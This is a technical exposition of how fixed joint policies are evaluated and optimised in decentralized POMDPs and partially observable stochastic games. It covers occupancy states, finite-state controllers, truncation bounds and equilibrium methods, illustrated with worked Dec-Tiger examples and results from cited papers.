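Some observations may be public, meaning that every agent receives them and knows that the others do. The planner can then prepare a separate decision rule for each public history. Escudie and colleagues call the distribution over states and private histories, given one public history, an informed occupancy state. The original occupancy state is the average of these distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the public histories.

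Let w be the public part of the next observation. To update the distribution after w, one keeps only the entries of τ(μ,π_t) whose latest observation includes w, then divides by their total, ω(w | μ,π_t), which is the probability of w. Write τ(μ,π_t,w) for the result. The recursion becomes

v_t(μ) = ρ(μ,π_t) + γ Σ_w ω(w | μ,π_t) v_{t+1}(τ(μ,π_t,w)).

The update is now random because it depends on w, which the planner can't predict.

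Suppose a bell rings after the first step of Dec-Tiger if both agents heard the same side. This happens with probability 0.745. The value from then on is 13.34 if the bell rings and −10.775 if it doesn't. If the agents ignore the bell, the average is 7.19, as before. But they could agree to listen for the rest of the game whenever it doesn't ring, which is worth −4. That change raises the value of the whole policy from 5.19 to 6.92.

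In this example, each agent can work out the joint history from the bell and its own sound, but the planner can't. When the bell rings, the planner still considers the tiger equally likely to be on either side. So even after the planner updates its distribution on the bell, which the agents also observe, that distribution differs from the joint belief.

If nothing is public, there is one distribution at each time and the update is deterministic again. If all actions and observations are public, each public history is a complete joint history, so only the state remains uncertain and the distribution becomes the joint belief.

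Delayed communication is an intermediate case. If the agents broadcast their observations with a delay of k steps, then at time t they all know the joint history up to time t−k. Oliehoek shows that, for deterministic policies, the planner then needs only a distribution over the current state and the last k joint observations.

### How the idea developed

Control theorists had a version of this construction long before it had its current name. Mahajan and Mannan trace their field to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's work on teams that decide once, and to Hans Witsenhausen's work on teams that make decisions over time. In 1973 Witsenhausen published a "standard form" for problems in which the order of decisions is fixed in advance. Its distribution is over the random inputs and the actions taken so far. Each step consists of choosing a complete rule from observations to actions, as the planner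 does here. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) explains that this form moves the whole cost to the end of the problem.

In *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, Yüksel (2018) writes that Witsenhausen's standard form showed that any such team problem may admit a dynamic programme. Witsenhausen had not established that the recursion is well defined when observations and actions can take a continuum of values, but Yüksel reformulated it and proved that it is. This difficulty does not arise in a POSG with finite sets.

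*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses the agents' common knowledge by introducing an imaginary coordinator, who sees only a shared memory and gives each agent a "prescription", a rule from its local information to an action. The coordinator's distribution is over the current state and the agents' current observations and local memories, given the shared memory. If the shared memory is always empty and each agent remembers all its actions and observations, this is a distribution over states and joint histories.

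A small example from their paper shows how common information reduces the number of comparisons. Two agents each act once, after seeing a common signal and a private signal. Every signal and action is binary, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of complete strategies. A coordinator who knows the common signal compares only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of that signal, or 32 in total.

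In 2013, Oliehoek brought the idea to Dec-POMDPs without communication, using two plan-time statistics. One, for policies that may randomise, is a distribution over joint histories of actions and observations. It can leave out the state because b_0 and the joint history determine the joint belief. The other, for deterministic policies, is a distribution over states and joint observation histories. Because it leaves out the actions, different past policies can have the same distribution, as they do in Dec-Tiger.

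The occupancy state of Dibangoye and colleagues, published the same year, is a distribution over states and joint histories of actions and observations. In their work, as in Oliehoek's, one planner chooses the whole team's decision rules, so it always knows the distribution.

Opponents in a zero-sum game have no such planner. Each player knows only its own decision rules, so neither can compute the occupancy state. Escudie and colleagues give each player an "occupancy set", which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own rules. Suppose Ann and Bob are opponents in a game with Dec-Tiger's states and sounds, both listen at time 0, and the histories record actions. Counting only deterministic choices, Ann's set at time 1 has three members, one for each action Bob could have chosen, and Bob's set also has three. The two sets share only the actual occupancy state, which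 is the distribution that results when both listen.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar set for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Both players see the state but not each other's actions. Each occupancy state is a probability distribution over the current state and both players' histories, which list past states and the player's own actions. The leader's "credible set" contains one occupancy state for every sequence of decision rules the follower might have used. Because the histories include the states, one can compute each player's expected reward so far, F_t, from the occupancy state. The method needs F_t because two occupancy states in the set can have the same probabilities for the current state but different expected rewards so far.

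## Limited memory, infinite horizons and the cost of evaluation

The backward recursion needs one value for every pair of hidden state and joint history, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the policy is deterministic, the histories only need to include observations. Dec-Tiger has two states and four joint observations, so there are 2 × 4^t pairs at time t, counting from t = 0. The third step therefore needs 32 values and the tenth needs 524,288. If the policy randomises and the histories have to include actions, the tenth step needs about 2 × 10^14.

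Oliehoek and Amato give the cost of evaluating one deterministic joint policy as

O( |S| · |O|^{nT} ),

where |S| is the number of states, |O| is the size of the largest individual observation set and n is the number of agents. The cost is therefore exponential in both the number of agents and the horizon. The factor for the states is a little optimistic. Each value before the last step is an average over all next states and joint observations, so a direct calculation takes about |S|² |O|^{n(T−1)} multiplications. This is more than the formula allows if there are more states than joint observations. In a benchmark where two robots push boxes, with 100 states and 25 joint observations, it is about four times more.

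### Replacing the history with what the policy remembers

The recursion depends on the history only because the policy uses it to choose actions. It can therefore omit any part of the history that the policy doesn't use.

For a deterministic policy with a finite horizon, it is enough to keep the joint continuation, drawn as one tree per agent. Let q be the tuple of the agents' current trees, a_q the joint action at their roots, and q_o the tuple of subtrees that follows joint observation o. Then

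V(s,q) = r_i(s,a_q) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a_q) V(s′,q_o),

with value 0 when no steps remain. All histories that lead to the same q share one value.

The saving can be large. Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger follow the three-step policy from the running example three times, forgetting everything after each round. Over nine steps there are 174,762 pairs of state and joint observation history. But each agent has only one possible subtree at the start of a round, two after the first sound and three after the second, so evaluation needs only 2 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 28 values per round, or 84 in total.

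A tree still grows with the horizon if its branches stay different. A finite-state controller avoids this by allowing loops. It has a fixed set of nodes, chooses an action based on the current node, and moves to another node when an observation arrives. Let q now be the tuple of the agents' current nodes, π(a | q) the probability of joint action a, and η(q′ | q,a,o) the probability that the next nodes are q′. The value with a finite horizon satisfies

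V_t(s,q) = Σ_a π(a | q) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) Σ_{q′} η(q′ | q,a,o) V_{t+1}(s′,q′) ], with V_T = 0.

This follows from the recursion over histories. Suppose first that the memory updates are deterministic, so every joint history h leads to one tuple of nodes q(h). We show by backward induction that V_t(s,h) depends on h only through q(h). At time T every value is zero, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds at time t+1. On the right-hand side of the history recursion, h appears only in π(a | h) and in V_{t+1}(s′,hao). The first equals π(a | q(h)), because the controllers choose actions from their nodes. The second depends only on s′ and on the nodes after hao, which q(h), a and o determine. The claim therefore holds at time t.

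If the memory updates are random, the history no longer determines the nodes. The chain then runs over states and nodes, and V_t(s,h) is the average of V_t(s,q) over the nodes the agents may have reached after h.

The controller equation is exact if the next joint action depends on the past only through the current nodes, and the next nodes depend on the past only through the current nodes, joint action and joint observation. It is still exact when the nodes omit useful information about the past, although the controller's value is then lower.

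#### Variants of the controller

The controllers described so far are Moore controllers, in which the action depends only on the node. In a Mealy controller, the action also depends on the latest observation. One can evaluate a Mealy controller by adding the latest joint observation to the pair of state and joint node. Oliehoek and Amato note that any Mealy controller has an equivalent Moore controller, which may need one node for each combination of old node and observation.

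Controllers can also share a source of randomness, which Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) call a correlation device in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. It is a small random process that all agents can see and that carries no information about the state or anyone's observations. Its current position becomes one more entry in q, and the equation otherwise stays the same.

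Their example has two states, two actions A and B, and uninformative observations. In the first state, the team earns R and moves to the second state if both agents choose A. In the second state, it earns R if both choose B. Every other joint action gives a reward of −R. Agents with one node each who toss separate coins receive an average reward of −R/2 per step. With a shared coin, their average reward is 0. With two nodes each and no coin, they can alternate between A and B and earn R at every step. For γ = 0.9, the values of these three joint policies are −5R, 0 and 10R.

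Bernstein and colleagues prove that enough additional memory can always replace a correlation device without lowering the value from a given initial state. How much memory this takes was an open problem when they wrote.

### When there is no last step

With an infinite horizon, there is no V_T = 0 to start from. If the controllers do not change over time, however, neither do the values, and the time index disappears:

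V(s,q) = Σ_a π(a | q) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) Σ_{q′} η(q′ | q,a,o) V(s′,q′) ].

The unknown values now appear on both sides of the Bellman equation. Each pair (s,q) gives one linear equation, so with k nodes per agent there are |S| k^n equations and as many unknowns.

Discounting guarantees exactly one solution when γ is below 1. If we put any two tables of guesses, u and v, into the right-hand side and subtract the results, the immediate rewards cancel because they are the same for both. The difference at each pair is then γ times an average of the differences between u and v. An average can't exceed the largest difference, so the new tables are at most γ times as far apart as the old ones. An operation with this property is called a contraction. If u and v were both solutions, the operation would leave them unchanged, so the distance between them would be at most γ times itself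 and must therefore be zero.

The solution is unique because the number of pairs is fixed. If one kept whole histories instead, adding c/γ^t to every value at time t would give another solution for any nonzero constant c, so one would have to require the values to stay bounded.

In matrix form the equation is V = r + γPV, where r contains the expected immediate rewards and P the transition probabilities between pairs. Solving this linear system directly gives V = (I − γP)^{−1} r. Alternatively, one can start with any table of values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. When agents have different rewards, one matrix inversion is enough for all of them, because they share P.

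#### One case by hand

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger always open the left door, and γ = 0.9. Each controller has a single node, so the only unknowns are x, the value with the tiger on the left, and y, the value with it on the right. The tiger's position resets after each step:

x = −50 + 0.9 × (x + y)/2,

y = 20 + 0.9 × (x + y)/2.

Averaging the two equations gives m = −15 + 0.9m, where m = (x + y)/2, so m = −150. The second term in each equation is then −135, so x = −185 and y = −115. Bernstein and colleagues use this policy as the starting point of a search and list the same average, −150.

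Applying the Bellman equations repeatedly, starting from a table of zeros, gives averages of −15, −28.5 and −40.65 after the first three sweeps, −97.70 after ten and −149.996 after a hundred.

#### Controllers that listen first

Listening forever is worth −20. According to Oliehoek and Amato, the best deterministic controllers with at most three nodes each do better. One agent listens until it has heard the tiger on the left twice in a row, then opens the right door and starts again. The other waits for two sounds from the right and opens the left door. The nine pairs of nodes and two tiger positions give 18 equations, and solving them gives a value of −14.12.

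The value is negative because the agents are waiting for different evidence and rarely open a door together. With six nodes each, they can repeat the three-step policy from the running example forever. Each round gives a reward of −2 at each of the first two steps and an average reward of 9.19 at the third, wherever the tiger is. Its discounted value is −2 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 9.19 = 3.64. Each round starts three steps after the previous one and so counts 0.729 times as much, which makes the total 3.64/(1 − 0.729) = 13.45.

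Without discounting, both totals would be infinite. Oliehoek and Amato describe the usual alternative, the average reward per step. This average is −15 for always opening the left door and 1.73 for repeating the three-step policy. Any finite number of bad steps at the start does not change the average, so it suits systems that run for a very long time.

### Cutting off the horizon

One can also evaluate a policy for a finite number of steps and ignore the rest. Let R be the largest absolute reward in the game. The rewards from time T on then contribute at most

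γ^T R + γ^{T+1} R + … = γ^T R / (1 − γ).

This is no more than ε if

T ≥ log( R / ((1 − γ)ε) ) / log(1/γ).

In Dec-Tiger, R is 101. With γ = 0.9, keeping the error to at most 1 requires 66 steps, and keeping it to at most 0.1 requires 88. With γ = 0.99, keeping the error to at most 1 requires 918 steps. The bound assumes the worst reward at every omitted step, so the actual error is usually smaller. For the agents who always open the left door, stopping after 66 steps changes the value by only 0.14.

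A recursion over complete histories is infeasible at a horizon of 66, since the last step would have about 3 × 10^39 pairs. For controllers, each additional step requires only one more sweep over the same table.

Bernstein and colleagues use a bound of this form to decide when to stop their search. With a single agent, one can measure how close a policy is to optimal from the change between two successive value functions, but they had no such test for several agents. Their stopping rule requires caution because the bound limits the omitted rewards of only one policy. The difference between two policies' omitted rewards can be twice the bound, if one policy earns R at every omitted step and the other loses R.

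### Solving the equations faster

Tottori and Kobayashi (2021), in *Forward and Backward Bellman Equations Improve the Efficiency of the EM Algorithm*, combine the equation for V with one that runs forward in time. Let F(s,q) be the expected discounted number of visits to the pair (s,q), and let μ_0(s,q) be its probability at the start. Then

F(s,q) = μ_0(s,q) + γ Σ_{s′,q′} P(s,q | s′,q′) F(s′,q′),

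where (s′,q′) is now the earlier pair. The value of the joint policy is the sum of F(s,q) times the expected immediate reward at each pair. When both agents always open the left door, F is 5 for each tiger position, which gives 5 × (−50) + 5 × 20 = −150 again. F accumulates the occupancy probabilities of all future steps in one table, much as V accumulates the rewards.

Their algorithm improves controllers step by step and needs both tables after every change. They compare three ways to compute them:

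- adding up the terms for each time step until a fixed cut-off;
- inverting the matrix, at a cost proportional to the cube of the number of pairs;
- repeated sweeps, at a cost proportional to the square of the number of pairs for each sweep.

Unlike the fixed cut-off, the sweeps can start from the tables for the previous controllers, which are often nearly right. They can also stop once the largest change in V during a sweep is below (1 − γ)ε/γ, because the remaining error is then below ε. For the agents who always open the left door, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, sweeps starting from zero meet this test after 70 sweeps, while the general bound requires 88 steps.

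Tottori and Kobayashi tested the methods on four benchmarks with two agents, two memory states per agent, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. They report that the fixed cut-off took about 1,000 steps (their formula gives 687 steps for rewards scaled between 0 and 1). The sweeps needed about as many for the first pair of controllers, but only about 10 for each later pair. Matrix inversion was faster than the fixed cut-off on the two problems with few states and slower on the two with many. The sweeps were faster than the fixed cut-off on all four.

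No method of solving the equations helps much if the controllers keep growing. Bernstein and colleagues start from the policy of always opening the left door and repeatedly add a node for every combination of an action and successor nodes chosen from the existing ones. After three rounds, each agent would have 2,187 nodes, which means 9.6 million equations. Removing nodes that are never useful reduces this to 255 nodes per agent and 130,050 equations. The value rises only from −150 to −98.9, still far below the value of listening forever. A variant that also adjusts the probabilities within existing nodes reaches −20 after one round and then stops improving.

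### How much memory is enough

Sinha and colleagues evaluate joint policies exactly over a finite horizon in Dec-POMDPs with limited memory. At each step, an agent uses its latest observation and stored memory state to choose an action and a new memory state. The hidden state, latest observations and stored memory states together form a Markov chain, so the evaluation requires one pass over the steps. Dec-Tiger with two memory states per agent has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of these at each step, or 3,200 over 100 steps. By comparison, there are about 8 × 10^59 pairs of state and joint observation history at the last step alone.

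The computation required grows linearly with the horizon and polynomially with the numbers of states, joint actions, joint observations and joint memory states. It still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each added agent multiplies the sizes of the joint sets. For example, ten agents with two memory states each have 1,024 joint memory states.

Sinha and colleagues use this evaluation in a search that improves one agent's policy at a time. These are the values of the policies they found:

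| Memory states per agent | Dec-Tiger, 50 steps | Dec-Tiger, 100 steps | Box pushing, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80.90 | −123.01 | 2228.57 |
| 2 | 54.11 | 120.30 | 2352.18 |
| 3 | 71.64 | 145.14 | 2410.70 |
| 4 | 69.71 | 152.04 | 2421.33 |

Two methods that base their policies on histories reach 170.90 and 170.91 on Dec-Tiger with 100 steps. Even four memory states may be too few to match them, but the results don't establish this. The limited-memory values are exact only for the policies that the search found, and better policies with the same memory may exist. One does exist at 50 steps, where the search found a value of 71.64 with three memory states but only 69.71 with four. An agent with four memory states can always leave one unused, so the best value with four is at least 71.64.

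Two memory states are nearly enough for Dec-Tiger. These policies can use a different rule at every time step, so they can repeat the three-step policy from the running example. After the first sound in a round, the agent stores which side it came from. After the second, it compares the new sound with the stored one, acts, and starts the next round. Thirty-three rounds and a final step of listening earn 33 × 5.1908 − 2 = 169.30, so almost all of the gap between 120.30 and 170.9 is due to the search.

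Box pushing needs even less memory: a policy with one memory state, which can use only the time and the latest observation, earns 92 per cent of what the search found with four. In a benchmark with two Mars rovers, values at 100 steps are between 251.95 and 253.93 for one to three memory states. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these problems are simpler than Dec-Tiger in one respect, although they are much larger, and that the field needs benchmarks in which memory matters more.

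### How the values move when the policy changes

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear in the values, but their solution is not a linear function of the policy. In *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, Anderson and Montúfar (2026) describe the set of value functions that memoryless policies can produce for a single agent with an infinite discounted horizon. A memoryless policy chooses action probabilities based only on the latest observation. Each policy's value function is a point in this set, with one coordinate per state.

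Earlier work by Dadashi and colleagues showed that this set is a union of polytopes, which have flat sides, when the agent sees the state. Changing the policy at a single state then moves the values along a straight line. Under partial observability, the sides can curve. Anderson and Montúfar prove that the set is always semi-algebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it exactly.

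The curve appears in Dec-Tiger if a single controller acts for both agents. Suppose it ignores all sounds, and at each step has both agents open the left door with probability p and listen otherwise. With γ = 0.9, let x and y again be the values with the tiger on the left and on the right. Solving the two equations gives

(x + y)/2 = −20 − 130p and y − x = 70p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

At p = 0 both values are −20, and at p = 1 they are −185 and −115. The midpoint between these two points is (−102.5, −67.5), but the policy with p = 1/2 has values of −116.8 and −53.2. The values follow a curve rather than a straight line because the controller can't choose a different p for each position of the tiger, so the same p affects both equations.

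The bend also makes the best policy depend on the initial distribution, whereas a fully observed problem has a policy that is best from every initial distribution. If the tiger is equally likely to start on either side, the best choice is p = 0. If it always starts on the right, the best choice is about p = 0.07, which gives −14.07. With that choice, the controller has a good chance of first opening the left door while the tiger is still on the right, without opening it too often afterwards.

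Anderson and Montúfar ran a standard gradient search 50 times on each of many randomly generated problems. Different starting policies often led to different final values under partial observability, but hardly did when the state was visible. Giving the agent some memory reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The theorem covers only a single agent without memory, and they leave policies with memory as an open problem.

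### Remembering only the recent past

A natural way to limit memory is to keep only the last ℓ observations and actions. The controller equation gives the exact value of a fixed joint policy with this memory if each possible sequence of remembered observations and actions is treated as a node.

Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, also remove the hidden state. They study infinite-horizon discounted games in which some information is common to all players and some is private, and each player may have its own reward. In their truncated game, the players know only the last ℓ additions to the common information and to their own private information. The state of this game is the window of common information. To compute rewards and transition probabilities, one starts from an arbitrary fixed distribution at the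 beginning of the window and updates it by Bayes' rule.

For any fixed set of strategies that use only these windows, the value in the truncated game differs from the value in the original game by at most

2R/(1 − γ)² × [ f(ℓ) + γ g(ℓ) ].

Here f(ℓ) bounds the error in the belief computed from the window instead of the full common history, and g(ℓ) bounds the effect of older private information on what becomes common next. Both must shrink to zero as ℓ grows, which means that old information must gradually become irrelevant.

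In their example, all players see a noisy signal about a hidden, changing global state, and each player's private state is redrawn at every step. In this setting, f(ℓ) = α^ℓ for some α below 1, and g(ℓ) = 0. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bound is 200 × 0.5^ℓ, so a window of 11 steps keeps the error below 0.1.

Sang and Maheshwari also prove that a Nash equilibrium of the truncated game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, provided that each player's private belief also depends less and less on old information. In the same example, no player can gain more than 1000 × 0.5^ℓ by deviating, and this bound is below 0.1 for a window of 14 steps.

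Both results also assume that the distribution over states and private information, given the common information, does not depend on the players' strategies. Dec-Tiger violates this assumption because its agents have no common information, so the distribution is the occupancy state, which depends on the policy. Dec-Tiger also lacks the required forgetting property, since the first sound stays as informative as the latest one while both agents listen.

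## Why the fixed-policy equation does not become an optimality equation

In a Markov decision process, a small change turns policy evaluation into optimisation. One replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all actions:

V*_t(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) V*_{t+1}(s′) ], with V*_T = 0.

In an MDP, the agent sees the state s before it acts, so it can take whichever action achieves the maximum. Replacing the fixed policy's choice with a maximum over actions fails in a Dec-POMDP, because the recursions assign values to hidden states and joint histories, which no agent knows during play.

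### Maximising with too much information

Putting a maximum into the recursion for history-state values gives

V_t(s,h) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′,hao) ].

The joint history no longer affects the values, because it did so only through π(a | h), which the maximum has removed. The equation is now that of a single controller who sees the state. In Dec-Tiger, that controller has both agents open the treasure's door at every step and earns 3 × 20 = 60 in three steps.

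Putting the maximum into the recursion for joint-history values gives

V_t(h) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s | h) r(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o | h,a) V_{t+1}(hao) ].

This controller doesn't see the tiger but hears every sound. Its best three-step policy is the majority rule described earlier, worth 13.02. The closest decision comes at time 1, after both agents have heard left. Opening the right door then earns 17.89 on average, but the tiger's position resets and the best last action is to listen, which brings the total to 15.89. Listening again at time 1 is worth more, at 16.45.

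Ann and Bob can't follow the majority rule without communicating. If Bob has heard one sound from each side, for example, his action under the rule depends on what Ann has heard. Maximizing separately at each joint history ignores the restriction that each agent can act only on their own history. Under this restriction, the best joint policy is worth only 5.19.

Oliehoek and colleagues use such over-informed controllers to obtain upper bounds on what a team can achieve. They compare three:

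- Q_MDP assumes that the state becomes visible after the current action. At the start of Dec-Tiger, the agents would listen once and then earn 20 twice, for a total of 38.
- Q_POMDP assumes that the agents always know the joint history.
- Q_BG assumes that each agent knows the joint history up to the previous step, plus its own latest observation. In Dec-Tiger, the agents would listen twice, by which time they know each other's first sound. If the first sounds agreed, both open the opposite door, and otherwise both listen. The value is −4 + 0.745 × 17.89 + 0.255 × (−2) = 8.815.

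| What the agents know when they act | Best value over three steps |
|---|---|
| The state, from the first step on | 60 |
| The state, from the second step on (Q_MDP) | 38 |
| The joint history (Q_POMDP) | 13.02 |
| The joint history with one step's delay (Q_BG) | 8.815 |
| Only their own histories | 5.19 |

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the three bounds always come in this order, with the true optimum below them. Their plot of four-step Dec-Tiger shows the same order.

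Multi-agent A* (MAA*) uses the bounds to search for joint policies, which it builds forwards from the first step. It adds a partial policy's expected reward so far to an upper bound on the reward from the remaining steps, and discards the partial policy if the total is below the value of a complete policy it has already found. For four-step Dec-Tiger, whose optimal value is 4.80, the search took five days with Q_MDP as the bound, 99 minutes with Q_POMDP and 53 minutes with Q_BG.

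### Two definitions of an optimal Q-function

Oliehoek and colleagues also ask whether a Dec-POMDP has an optimal Q-function, which would give the best achievable value of each action. They give two answers.

The first starts from an optimal joint policy π* and writes down its action values:

Q*_t(h,a) = Σ_s b(s | h) r(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o | h,a) Q*_{t+1}(hao, π*(hao)).

This is ordinary policy evaluation, applied to a policy that happens to be optimal. Given these values, a planner can recover an optimal policy by going forwards in time. At each step it chooses the joint decision rule δ that maximises

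Σ_h P(h) Q*_t(h, δ(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of h under the rules already chosen. Each of these problems is a Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which every player acts on private information, here its own history.

Computing Q* requires already knowing π*. In an MDP, a backward pass computes the best later actions as it goes. In a partially observable multi-agent game, the best decision rule for time t+1 depends on how likely each joint history is, which depends on the rules for times 0 to t, and a backward pass has not computed those yet.

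The first definition also leads to poor actions after a mistake. If both agents open the right door at time 0 in Dec-Tiger and then follow π*, they act as if they had listened, and the remaining two steps are worth −9.29. Agents who took the mistake into account would listen twice, which is worth −4.

The second definition repairs both problems by making the past an argument. Let φ = (π_0, …, π_{t−1}) be the past joint policy, and write φδ for φ followed by the decision rule δ. For deterministic rules, with a = δ(h),

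Q*_t(h,φ,δ) = Σ_s b(s | h) r(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o | h,a) Q*_{t+1}(hao, φδ, δ′),

where δ′ is the decision rule for time t+1 that maximises the average of Q*_{t+1}(h′, φδ, δ′) over the joint histories h′ that φδ can produce. One can compute this backwards, for every possible past, and then read off an optimal policy forwards. Oliehoek and colleagues call it sequentially rational, a term from game theory for plans that remain optimal even in situations they were meant to avoid.

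The past joint policy can't be left out, because before the last step, a joint history and a joint action have no optimal value unless one assumes some past policy.

In Dec-Tiger, for example, suppose Ann and Bob have both listened twice and heard left every time. Under the running policy, Ann expects 11.06 from opening the right door and 3.72 from listening. Now suppose Bob's decision rule for time 0 was instead to open a door with probability 0.8. He happened to listen, so the joint history is the same, but Ann doesn't know he listened. If he had opened a door, the tiger's position would have been reset, she could learn nothing from her first sound about where it is now, and Bob would only listen at the last step. Weighing both possibilities, Ann expects −2.46 from opening the door and −0.45 from listening. Changing Bob's earlier decision rule has therefore changed her best action at the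 same joint history from opening the door to listening.

The drawback of the second definition is the number of pasts it must consider. Oliehoek (2013) notes that even if the maximisation were fast, the method would save at most one time step over trying every joint policy.

### How many joint policies there are

With n agents, |A| actions and |O| observations for each, and horizon T, the number of deterministic joint policies is

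|A|^{ n(|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) }.

Dec-Tiger has 3^6 = 729 deterministic joint policies for two steps, about 4.8 million for three, 2 × 10^14 for four and 4 × 10^29 for five. The number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Randomised policies add infinitely many more, but a team never needs them because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that deciding whether any joint policy in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP reaches a given value is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. Here the proposed solution is a joint policy, and one can check it with the fixed-policy recursion. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in NEXP, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.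 The corresponding single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

### Maximising over whole decision rules

A maximum works again if the planner chooses complete decision rules instead of actions. The value then belongs to the occupancy state μ:

v*_t(μ) = max_{π_t} [ ρ(μ,π_t) + γ v*_{t+1}(τ(μ,π_t)) ], with v*_T = 0.

As before, ρ is the expected immediate reward and τ gives the next occupancy state. The planner knows μ, but the maximum is over joint decision rules with a separate part for each agent. This excludes any rule in which Bob acts on what Ann heard.

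Oliehoek's 2013 paper proves that such a distribution can replace the past joint policy in the second Q-function. This helps when many past joint policies lead to the same distribution. After three steps of Dec-Tiger, 4.78 million past joint policies produce 4,520 distributions. In the hotel1 benchmark, about 59,000 two-step policies produce 4 distributions.

Oliehoek also used the distributions to skip repeated work in a search related to MAA*. On four-step hotel1 with the loose Q_MDP bound, this reduced the number of partial policies created from 22,374 to 14. The tighter Q_BG bound left little repeated work to skip, and on six-step Dec-Tiger the number fell only from 204 to 192.

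The optimal value is also piecewise linear and convex in μ, because it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. The value of any fixed continuation is linear in μ, and the planner picks the best of finitely many deterministic continuations.

For example, suppose that both agents listen at time 0 with probability λ and otherwise both open the right door, and that they later remember only the sounds. Three of the continuations from time 1 have these values:

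| Continuation from time 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Listen twice | −4 |
| Listen, then open the right door after two lefts and otherwise listen | −6.33 + 8.09λ |
| Follow the running policy | −9.29 + 16.48λ |

The first continuation has the highest value of the three when λ is below 0.29, the second when λ is between 0.29 and 0.35, and the third when λ is above 0.35. The curve of the highest value against λ is flat up to 0.29, rises from there to 0.35, and then rises more steeply. Including more continuations may raise the middle of the curve, but it stays convex.

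The curve bends this way because the agents must use the same continuation in both cases. If they knew whether the doors had been opened, they could use the running policy in one case and listen in the other. For λ = 1/2, that would be worth (7.19 − 4)/2 = 1.60, while the best of the three continuations is worth −1.05.

Good algorithms for a single agent with a hidden state use the same shape. In their 2016 article, Dibangoye and colleagues adapt one of these algorithms to occupancy states and prove that it finds an optimal joint policy in finite time. The maximisation still takes a lot of computation. Dec-Tiger has 81 joint decision rules at time 1, 6,561 at time 2 and 43 million at time 3.

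### When the agents are opponents

A team can maximise the value because all its members have the same objective. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the shape of the value function depends on whose policy is fixed.

If both policies are fixed, the value is linear in the occupancy state, as for a team.

Suppose instead that only Ann's policy is fixed and Bob chooses his actions to minimise her reward. His best response minimises separately at each of his own histories. Each of his possible plans gives Ann a value that is linear in his belief about the state and her history. If he has finitely many plans, the minimum over them is piecewise linear and concave in that belief.

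In a one-step, zero-sum version of Dec-Tiger, Ann receives the usual team reward and Bob receives its negative. If Ann listens and Bob believes that the tiger is on the left with probability p, Ann's expected reward is −2 if Bob listens, 9 − 110p if he opens the left door and 110p − 101 if he opens the right one. Bob therefore opens whichever door he thinks is more likely to hide the tiger. Information helps the player who is choosing, so Ann's expected reward falls as Bob learns more, from −46 when p is 1/2 to −84.5 when p is 0.85 and −101 when he is certain.

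If neither policy is fixed, the recursion must use an equilibrium value instead of a maximum or a minimum. With p = 1/2 and no private information, in equilibrium Ann listens and Bob opens each door half the time, which gives her −46. Bob has to randomise because if he always opened the left door, Ann could open it too and lose only 15 on average.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study a game in which an adversary sees the state and chooses, within limits, what the agent observes. If the agent's policy is fixed and reacts only to the current observation, its worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum at each state. But they prove that in some of these games no policy, even one that uses the whole history, is best from every starting state. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always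 has a policy that is best from every starting state.

### Using fixed-policy values to find an equilibrium

Escudie and colleagues (2025) plan over the occupancy sets described earlier because neither player knows the occupancy state. They use point-based value iteration (PBVI), which approximates the optimal value by improving an estimate of it at sampled points. These points have to cover a space that grows exponentially with the horizon.

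Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, avoid approximating the optimal value everywhere. Their algorithm keeps one policy for each player and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the occupancy states that the two current policies produce, from the first step to the last.
2. Go back through them from the last step to the first. At each one, solve a linear program for each player, which finds the decision rule with the best guaranteed value against a minimising opponent. The program treats the player's own later rules as fixed and uses their worst-case value.
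3. Move the current rule only part of the way towards the new one, and add a little random exploration.

"Conservative" refers to the partial move. The method also needs to store the values of only one continuation per player, while PBVI accumulates many.

The experiments measure exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by deviating. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The table compares the new method (CPI) with PBVI and CFR+. CFR+ was developed for games such as poker and shifts each player towards actions that would have earned it more. Each entry gives the running time, then the exploitability. The paper states no unit for the running time.

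| Game and number of steps | CPI | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel, 10 | 100; 0.01 | 637; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| Broadcast channel, 100 | 1,920; 0.03 | out of time | 10,042; 0.2 |
| Matching pennies, 50 | 217; 0 | out of time | 718; 0.03 |
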